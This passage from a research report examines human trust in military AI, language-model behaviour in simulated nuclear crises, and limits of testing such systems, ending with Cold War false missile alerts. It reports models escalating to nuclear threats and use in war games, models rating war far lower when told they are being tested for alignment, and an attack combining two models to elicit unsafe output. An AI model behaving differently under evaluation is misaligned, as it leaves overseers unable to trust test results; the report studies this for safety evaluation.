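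In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Their summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while their comparison of the different kinds of advice gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. On either measure, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians.

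In the second set of figures, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets. Civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate for well-tested and less-tested advisers (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets' pattern is what calibrated trust should look like if the description of the testing is accurate. In this experiment, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, because Kahn and colleagues made the "well-tested" advice right or wrong at random too.

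To count actual mistakes, they looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change to the AI's correct answer (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

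The value in the last row is higher than in the first because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and background in AI.

The aversion figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. They cover 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Each participant played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected totals for all rounds with AI advice are similar, at about 524 and 1,560. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they change their answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as averse. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

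The finding that cadets showed less automation bias than civilians is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and they had chosen a military career. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the result. But in their analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict who would make the error, so what the cadets had learned about AI may not be the reason.

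### When nobody can check the answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

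The robot's opinions were random, though participants did not know it. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and with hindsight it was. But a participant who was right 72 per cent of the time and assumed the robot was equally accurate would have had even odds of being right whenever the two disagreed. On that assumption, reversing a little over half the time is close to what the formula would recommend. The mistake was to assume equal accuracy when the robot described itself as fallible and gave no evidence of its accuracy. Participants still rated it as highly intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more.

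### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the closest of these studies to real military work. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a detailed replica of an AI system that helps select targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

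*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is evidently the same research, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap disappeared when all participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

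This is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence that they trust AI too little, because the experiments measured approval of strikes, and preferring human sources is an error only if the AI's information is at least as good.

The result also seems to clash with the reports of hurried target reviews in Gaza, but participants in an experiment have no superior counting how many targets they approve. An organisation can also rely on AI far too much even when its officers are wary of it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if commanders write procedures telling staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, and testing individual officers for bias will not reveal the problem.

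Rejecting a machine's output can also kill people. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Stress may explain their decision better than any general distrust of computers.

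The Patriot accidents of 2003 were nearly the opposite of the Flight 655 case. Horowitz and Kahn trace them to an error in an automated aid, made worse by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In both cases, crews had very little time to identify an aircraft. An instruction to trust the computer less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have saved the passengers on Flight 655.

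### What officers and advisers say they trust

Senior officers are harder to recruit than cadets, and researchers have mostly asked them about their trust in AI instead of observing it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the armed forces choose generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

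Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust, but trust did not depend on whether China or Russia used the same technology.

These officers were selective in their trust, but they knew from the descriptions how many civilians the technology had killed and how many soldiers it had saved. An officer in a crisis has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing either number. Lushenko also acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

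Officers' stated trust also does not determine what they will do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they distrust. An officer may approve a tool because a superior wants it or because nothing better is available.

Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which the players, acting as a leader's advisers, trusted human sources more than machines. Some said that officials learn how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but have no such rule of thumb for an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate intelligence from human sources too. The policy specialists tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers asked whether the systems in the scenario were realistic.

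The players' trust also depended on the task. A tool for reducing casualties worried few of them, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some would have left the AI running during the crisis to see how well it did, without acting on its output. The exercise did not measure how strongly the players preferred human sources, and it took place before most officials had used a chatbot. Participants in the Carnegie exercise on Taiwan reacted similarly and wanted an AI's reasons before they would rely on it.

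### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from whether participants could check the answer. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image to go on, and they usually deferred to the system when it disagreed with them. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and they seldom switched to a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they had less to judge from. The Israeli participants stopped favouring human sources once they had more details.

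High stakes seem to make people more cautious about AI, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest. But Holbrook's participants followed the robot even though they believed that lives were at stake in the scenario. They were less willing to change their judgement of the people in the image from allies to enemies than from enemies to allies. High stakes may therefore make people reluctant to kill on anyone's advice, as well as reluctant to trust a machine. Such caution would be reassuring if a president received a false missile alarm, but dangerous if the alarm were true and people needed to evacuate.

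The effect of time pressure is less clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone at first and then, after a break of two weeks, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. Researchers often measure reliance on this kind of advice as follows:

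weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and the expert then settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert fully adopted its estimate.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they dropped correct assessments because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger because the hurried experts gave the AI more weight. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have found less reliance on automation when time is short, so the effect may depend on the task. Their experts also knew the work well and had an AI that was usually helpful, which would not be true of a crew facing its first real attack warning.

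Surveys and simulations can also measure different things. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations involving lethal force. They found that people may not consider a system's data at all, contrary to what most work in the field assumes. A simulation would show that someone was ignoring the screen, but that person could still report moderate trust in a survey.

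A system's past record also affects how well people catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A missile detector that has been right for ten years deserves a great deal of trust, but its crew will have had little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

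Such a crew could also make an error of omission, failing to act because the system raised no alert. The aircraft task could not measure this. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. For early warning, wrongly trusting the absence of an alert could be as serious as trusting a false alarm.

### From cadets to presidents

None of these experiments included a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification because fairly junior personnel do it, "rather than elites working in the White House". Their results and those from West Point apply best to people doing similar work, such as the duty teams who must report their confidence in a missile warning within four minutes. But the cadets were about 22 years old and had no experience of a warning centre. Lushenko's officers are closer to the commanders and planners who prepare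 options. The tabletop players most resemble a president's advisers, but the evidence from them is the least precise.

In the shortest crises, a president would hear only an officer's summary of the AI's output. If people give more weight to human sources, a finding from software could gain credibility when an officer reports it. The president might then trust the conclusion too much, even if the duty team had the right amount of doubt about the software.

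Disclosing the use of AI, as Shanahan proposes, would deal with that problem, but the Israeli results suggest that a president who heard "this assessment comes from AI" might discount sound information. More detail closed the gap in those experiments, but a president with seven minutes has little time for detail. An officer could still state in one sentence how often the system had been wrong in tests and whether a radar or an analyst had confirmed its finding, which would be more useful than the label alone.

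Leaders may also rely on AI less than junior staff do because they are surer of themselves. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round right changed their answers on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Rosbach's more experienced and self-assured pathologists also relied on the AI less. Relying less on AI is reasonable when confidence reflects skill, and the pathologists had years of cases behind them. But a president's confidence about a nuclear attack would rest on a few exercises at most.

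### What has been shown to help

Explanations have the best experimental support of any remedy for algorithm aversion, based on the Israeli study, but it is less certain that they improve decisions. If an explanation makes people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, it replaces too little trust with too much. The explanation may also be inaccurate. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

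A display for missile-base alerts could apply this by showing the satellite image first and asking the analyst to mark any fuel trucks before the software reveals its assessment. Participants in the aircraft, drone and pathology experiments also answered before seeing the machine's answer. Staff in a warning centre will often see the machine's answer first, which could make them more dependent on it than these experiments suggest. Asking the analyst first is promising, but none of the experiments compared the two orders.

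Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested also affects how they use it. The cadets responded strongly to this information, whereas in the nine-country study it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than the average participant. The information is easy to display, but it helps only if the testing resembles the situation at hand.

The case for training rests largely on a study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues, which did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the result. Horowitz, a coauthor of the study, told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces. An academy could find out whether the training works by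 giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class a term early and testing everyone before the other half began.

The length of the training may matter. If the curve in the nine-country study reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could move officials from mild wariness to the point where people defer most. Wehsener and colleagues leave open whether it is better to teach policymakers about AI or to give them access to AI experts. A president has little time for courses, so having an expert on the call seems more realistic.

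For warning crews, the finding about highly accurate aids suggests that exercises should include false alarms and attacks that the software misses, so that crews practise noticing both. Instructors should also score how often crews reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. If they scored only the acceptance of wrong advice, a crew could earn a perfect score by ignoring the software, and it would be no better prepared for a case like the Vincennes, in which the computer was right.

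## Whether advice from an opaque model can be tested well enough to rely on

An officer can tell a president how often a system has been wrong only if someone has measured its error rate. That measurement is part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the work of showing that a system meets its specification and suits its real use. With an opaque model, testers mostly give it inputs and study its outputs. Advice in a nuclear crisis, unlike launch detection, can't be scored against known correct answers, so researchers have put language models through simulated crises to see how they behave.

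### Three models play nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

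Each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other side's next move and announced an intention. Each also chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An accident rule occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew about the accident.

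| Share of each model's games in which it reached at least this level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| The level Payne calls tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. At least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The matching figures may explain why King's College London wrote about threats while Peters wrote about use.

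Even the second figure, 95 per cent, counts threats as well as use. Payne's scale places the threat of a strategic strike above the limited use of nuclear weapons, so a model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat counts as having reached tactical use. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing the threat was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The models did use nuclear weapons in some games, but 95 per cent is an upper limit on the share.

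All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule turned two of its actions, a final warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, into all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot, especially for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest action per game was nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with one, the median was between a strategic threat and a final warning, and it won six out of eight. All three all-out wars happened in games with deadlines. This is worrying for missile warning, where the president always has a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the stakes may have caused some of the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

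The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight concessions available. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly.

### Models asked for advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models in a way closer to how a staff might use them. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend what a particular country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffled the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

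In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

These results look far milder than Payne's, partly because they are measured per answer instead of per game. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). A rate that seems negligible for one answer could matter in a long crisis if staff consult the model many times.

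The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, an earlier test with 400 scenarios, found that models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The two tests used different models and asked different questions, so nobody could have predicted the later result from the earlier one. To know how a model will answer its questions, a government probably has to test that model on those questions.

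Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human participants for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities, not experts. The students and models worked through the same exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire, choosing each time from three to six options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent.

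Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students little more often than that. Agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise and lowest in the Arctic one, so models may resemble people more in civil emergencies than in rivalries between states. These results don't show whether the students or the models chose better.

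An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did recruit experts. It gave 214 national security specialists, in 48 teams, a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. The overall pattern of choices was similar. But GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4o, the newest, did so for only nine. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. All three models are now long out of date, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will behave more like an expert.

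### Where the escalation comes from

How a model behaves when playing a leader is weak evidence of how it would advise one. The briefing for Payne's models described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks, so a cautious model would have been playing the part badly. The rules also rewarded whichever side was more forceful. Each choice took effect at once, whereas a leader can reject an adviser's recommendation, ask for alternatives or listen to someone else.

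Still, a model that never concedes when it plays a leader in the games may also leave out concessions when it drafts options for a real one. A president would have trouble noticing that an option was missing. Researchers could test this by asking models to draft options and counting how often a concession appears.

It is also unclear why the models escalated. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves, while Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who write about nuclear war games, point to training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson (2026), who work at the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the game's objectives may be responsible. They had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, the two sides held nuclear demonstrations but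 avoided war. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. In their game, unlike Payne's, players initially had no assigned goal and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, so they propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether players have an assigned goal and whether they have a menu.

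The answer would matter for advice because whoever asks a model a question also gives it a goal. If League and Dawson are right, a president who asks how to win a crisis might receive much more dangerous options than one who asks how to end it. Training staff to phrase requests carefully would then reduce the risk. If the cause is the training text, careful phrasing would help less, and the developer would have to change the model.

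### Advice that changes when someone asks again

A single test answer is of little use if the model would answer differently a minute later. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same recommendation all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A president who received one of those answers could not tell from it that asking again might have produced a different kind of advice.

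Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found the same problem in written advice. They asked five models to advise a president in a crisis over Taiwan and scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, texts scored an average of 0.08 when words were replaced with synonyms and 0.37 when the meaning was changed. All five models gave answers that differed by more than rephrasing could explain.

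Rewording a question can change a model's advice even when the random element that normally varies its output is turned off. Shrivastava and colleagues turned off this randomness and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had. Such a system would therefore seem reliable to an officer who repeated the same request, but a colleague who phrased it differently might receive different advice.

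Consistency also doesn't prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation questions, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a precise but wrong figure. To detect this kind of bias, testers need something outside the model to compare it with.

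### One added sentence

Models may also behave differently when they appear to be under test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. Each scenario described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times with the plain question and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added in front.

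The added sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 afterward. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

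So a tester who announced the test's purpose would have measured a more peaceful model than the one a staff would later use. The experiment doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone, because the phrase "human values" might make a model more cautious even if the word "tested" had no effect. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when nobody mentions a test but the scenario looks like one, as a border dispute between Red and Blue does.

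Chupilkin advises auditors to compare open tests with less obvious ones, and to vary the facts systematically instead of recording only whether the answer sounds acceptable. A warning centre could go further and feed the system invented cases in the same format as its daily reports. The centre would have to keep these cases apart from the live warning network, because a training tape caused the false alarm of 1979.

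### How many trials are enough

Suppose that testers could overcome these problems and had a task with right and wrong answers. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials that a system at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record:

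(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. If the system made one error, testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. At that rate, a detector that examined 1,000 harmless heat sources a day would raise a false alarm every ten days on average.

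The trials also have to resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, argues that a single failure does not make an AI system defective, because testers can probably always find some input that makes it fail. The relevant measure is the error rate, and measuring it requires a test that includes each kind of input about as often as it will occur in service. Engineers have long used methods that cover many combinations of conditions with few tests. These methods can find faults but cannot produce a valid error rate without information about how common each condition is.

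A test set that matches real-world frequencies will contain few of the rarest cases, which is a problem when those cases matter most. If, for example, one input in 10,000 comes from a crisis, a representative set of 30,000 inputs would contain about three crisis cases. A system that is always right in peacetime but wrong in one crisis case in five would get all three right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent), and would then have a perfect record over all 30,000 inputs.

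Testers could examine crises separately, but they would need about 30 independent crises without an error to show an error rate below one in ten. Scharre pointed out that for the gravest crises, they have no cases to test on. Historical crises are an imperfect substitute because a model's training data may include how they ended. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. A model that gives excellent advice on the Cuban missile crisis may likewise be repeating what leaders did at the time.

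Simulated crises are easier to produce in bulk. Claude gave thousands of answers to the benchmark's escalation scenarios without recommending nuclear use, but answers to the same scenario tend to be similar, so the safer value for n is 76, the number of scenarios. This supports the claim that Claude would recommend nuclear use in fewer than about 4 per cent of similar scenarios (3 ÷ 76), but only if the 76 are a fair sample.

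One objection is that nobody has tested human advisers in 30,000 crises either. League and Dawson argue that AI should be judged against human play, not perfection, and the same reasoning applies to advice. But a president with several human advisers has some protection against one person's blind spot because people differ from one another, whereas copies of one model all have the same blind spots.

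### What explanations, confidence and agreement can show

An explanation is useful when it contains facts that staff can check. If the explanation for a recommendation to wait is that radar has not confirmed a launch, an officer can check the radar data. But the officer cannot tell from the explanation whether the missing confirmation influenced the recommendation.

Payne tried to strengthen that link by making the models write their assessments before they chose an action, with mixed results. Claude wrote that it would go no further than strategic threats, and it never did. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but didn't act on it. An explanation's tone can also mislead. Solopova and colleagues found that the models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability, even though the actions they chose became more severe from the first round to the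 second. Explanations can make people accept more of a system's advice, so a reassuring but inaccurate explanation could be worse than no explanation.

Testers can learn more about a model's reasons by changing the facts of a case than by asking the model to explain itself. They could present the same case many times, with and without radar confirmation, and see whether the recommendation changes. Chupilkin's experiment measured the influence of each fact this way, without asking the models for reasons.

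A stated confidence of 90 per cent is informative if the model is right about nine times in ten when it gives that figure. Testers can check this for everyday forecasts, such as whether a unit will move tomorrow. Very high confidence is much harder to check. By the arithmetic above, supporting a figure of 99.99 per cent would take about 30,000 forecasts, all correct.

A model that forecasts ordinary events well may still fail on rare ones. The models in Payne's games usually predicted their opponents fairly well but missed GPT-5.2's sudden escalations near a deadline. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted a milder move than the opponent made. Staff can also gauge a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, since research cited by Shrivastava and colleagues links inconsistent answers to invented information.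 Consistent answers are still weak evidence of accuracy, so this check is mainly useful for spotting answers to distrust.

Agreement between models is easy to overrate. If three models were each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in one case in 1,000. But if a shared flaw misled all three in 5 per cent of cases, they would all be wrong at least 50 times as often. There is good reason to suspect shared flaws, because one sentence pushed all 20 of Chupilkin's models in the same direction, even though they came from 13 groups of developers. Disagreement is more useful to a staff because it shows that at least one model's answer needs checking.

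### Testing AI in command systems

Testing becomes harder still when models work as agents, which choose their own sources, use other software and pass tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 published testing practices, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, to see how much confidence such testing could justify. It concluded that agents undermine assumptions those practices depend on.

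Established test methods assume that repeated tests are independent and that the system doesn't change between them. An agent works in many steps, each using the output of the one before. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right and any mistake spoils the result, the agent will complete the task correctly only 82 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers earlier work also changes with use. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of the situation at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its guesses along with real observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour may drift even without a software update, so old test results gradually stop applying.

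Testing each part of a system separately is not enough either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models, used alone, each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's requests. By combining them, the attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

Richard and colleagues think the available methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They consider narrower claims achievable if the methods mature, and they recommend several practical steps:

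- Approve an agent only for a declared role and stated conditions.
- Run the same task repeatedly from the same starting point to measure normal variation, so that staff can recognise a real change.
- Write fixed rules that block certain actions unless a person has authorised them, whatever the model outputs.
- Keep a frozen copy of the approved system, and give it some of the live system's inputs to see whether the two have drifted apart.
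- Set a date or event after which test results expire, and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Richard and colleagues would also reopen the approval of the whole system whenever someone adds an agent, and buy models from more than one supplier to reduce the risk of shared failures. These proposals are sensible but mostly untried in command centres. Several come from civilian fields such as aviation and self-driving cars, where engineers can describe the operating conditions far more completely than a commander can describe a war. Richard and colleagues tested no agents themselves and worked from public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

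For questions without a right answer, Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each one several times, shuffling the options, varying the country, and reporting refusals. They also recommend checking whether the listed options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. They want future researchers to give human experts the same scenarios, which would show how much experts disagree. Rival states could also use these methods without revealing their systems.

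How far testing can justify relying on a model depends on the task. If a language model summarises sensor reports, testers can compare its summaries with the reports. They could place a contradictory radar reading in each of 3,000 varied sets of reports and count how often the summary left it out. If no summary did, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model omits such readings less than once in 1,000 times, at least for similar reports. No comparable test exists for a recommendation to strike or to wait. Testers can reject a model whose recommendations change from one run to the next, but they cannot show that a consistent model gives good advice.

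## Whether the data behind the advice can be verified in time

A model that passes every test of its summaries will still mislead a leader if the reports it summarises are wrong. Warning centres, spy agencies and planning staffs have all acted on bad data, for very different reasons. The remedy depends on how the data went wrong, because a check that catches a forged message will not catch a genuine one that is ten years out of date.

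### Alarms with nothing in the sky

American warning crews often see doubtful data. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. None of the detections was an attack. Four events in that period led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two involved real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two originated in NORAD's own computers.

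On 9 November 1979, NORAD's system indicated a mass attack because simulated data had got into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion and blames software that simulated a Soviet attack. A NORAD review board spent four months looking for the cause, according to its report, which the National Security Archive has also published. The Pentagon's investigator never managed to reproduce the failure, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

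NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site to avoid testing software on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Before the site opened, a similar but smaller incident occurred in March 1980, when a simulated target was mistaken for a real one during a test of a radar not yet in service. NORAD called a conference about a minute after the simulation began, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

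The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which was in the equipment that assembled the messages, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the command's bomber crews soon started their engines.

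Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false. The satellites and a coastal radar also sent their readings directly to each post, and these showed no missiles. The numbers on the displays did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. An AI system that took its input only from NORAD's processed messages would not have had the direct readings, which were the best check, though it might still have detected that the numbers made no sense.

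NORAD made simple repairs. It changed the format of the line-check messages so that they no longer resembled a warning, and it installed a display that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending out. New software traced each message through assembly to make sure that what went out matched what had come in. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews.

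Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

### Genuine reports that mislead

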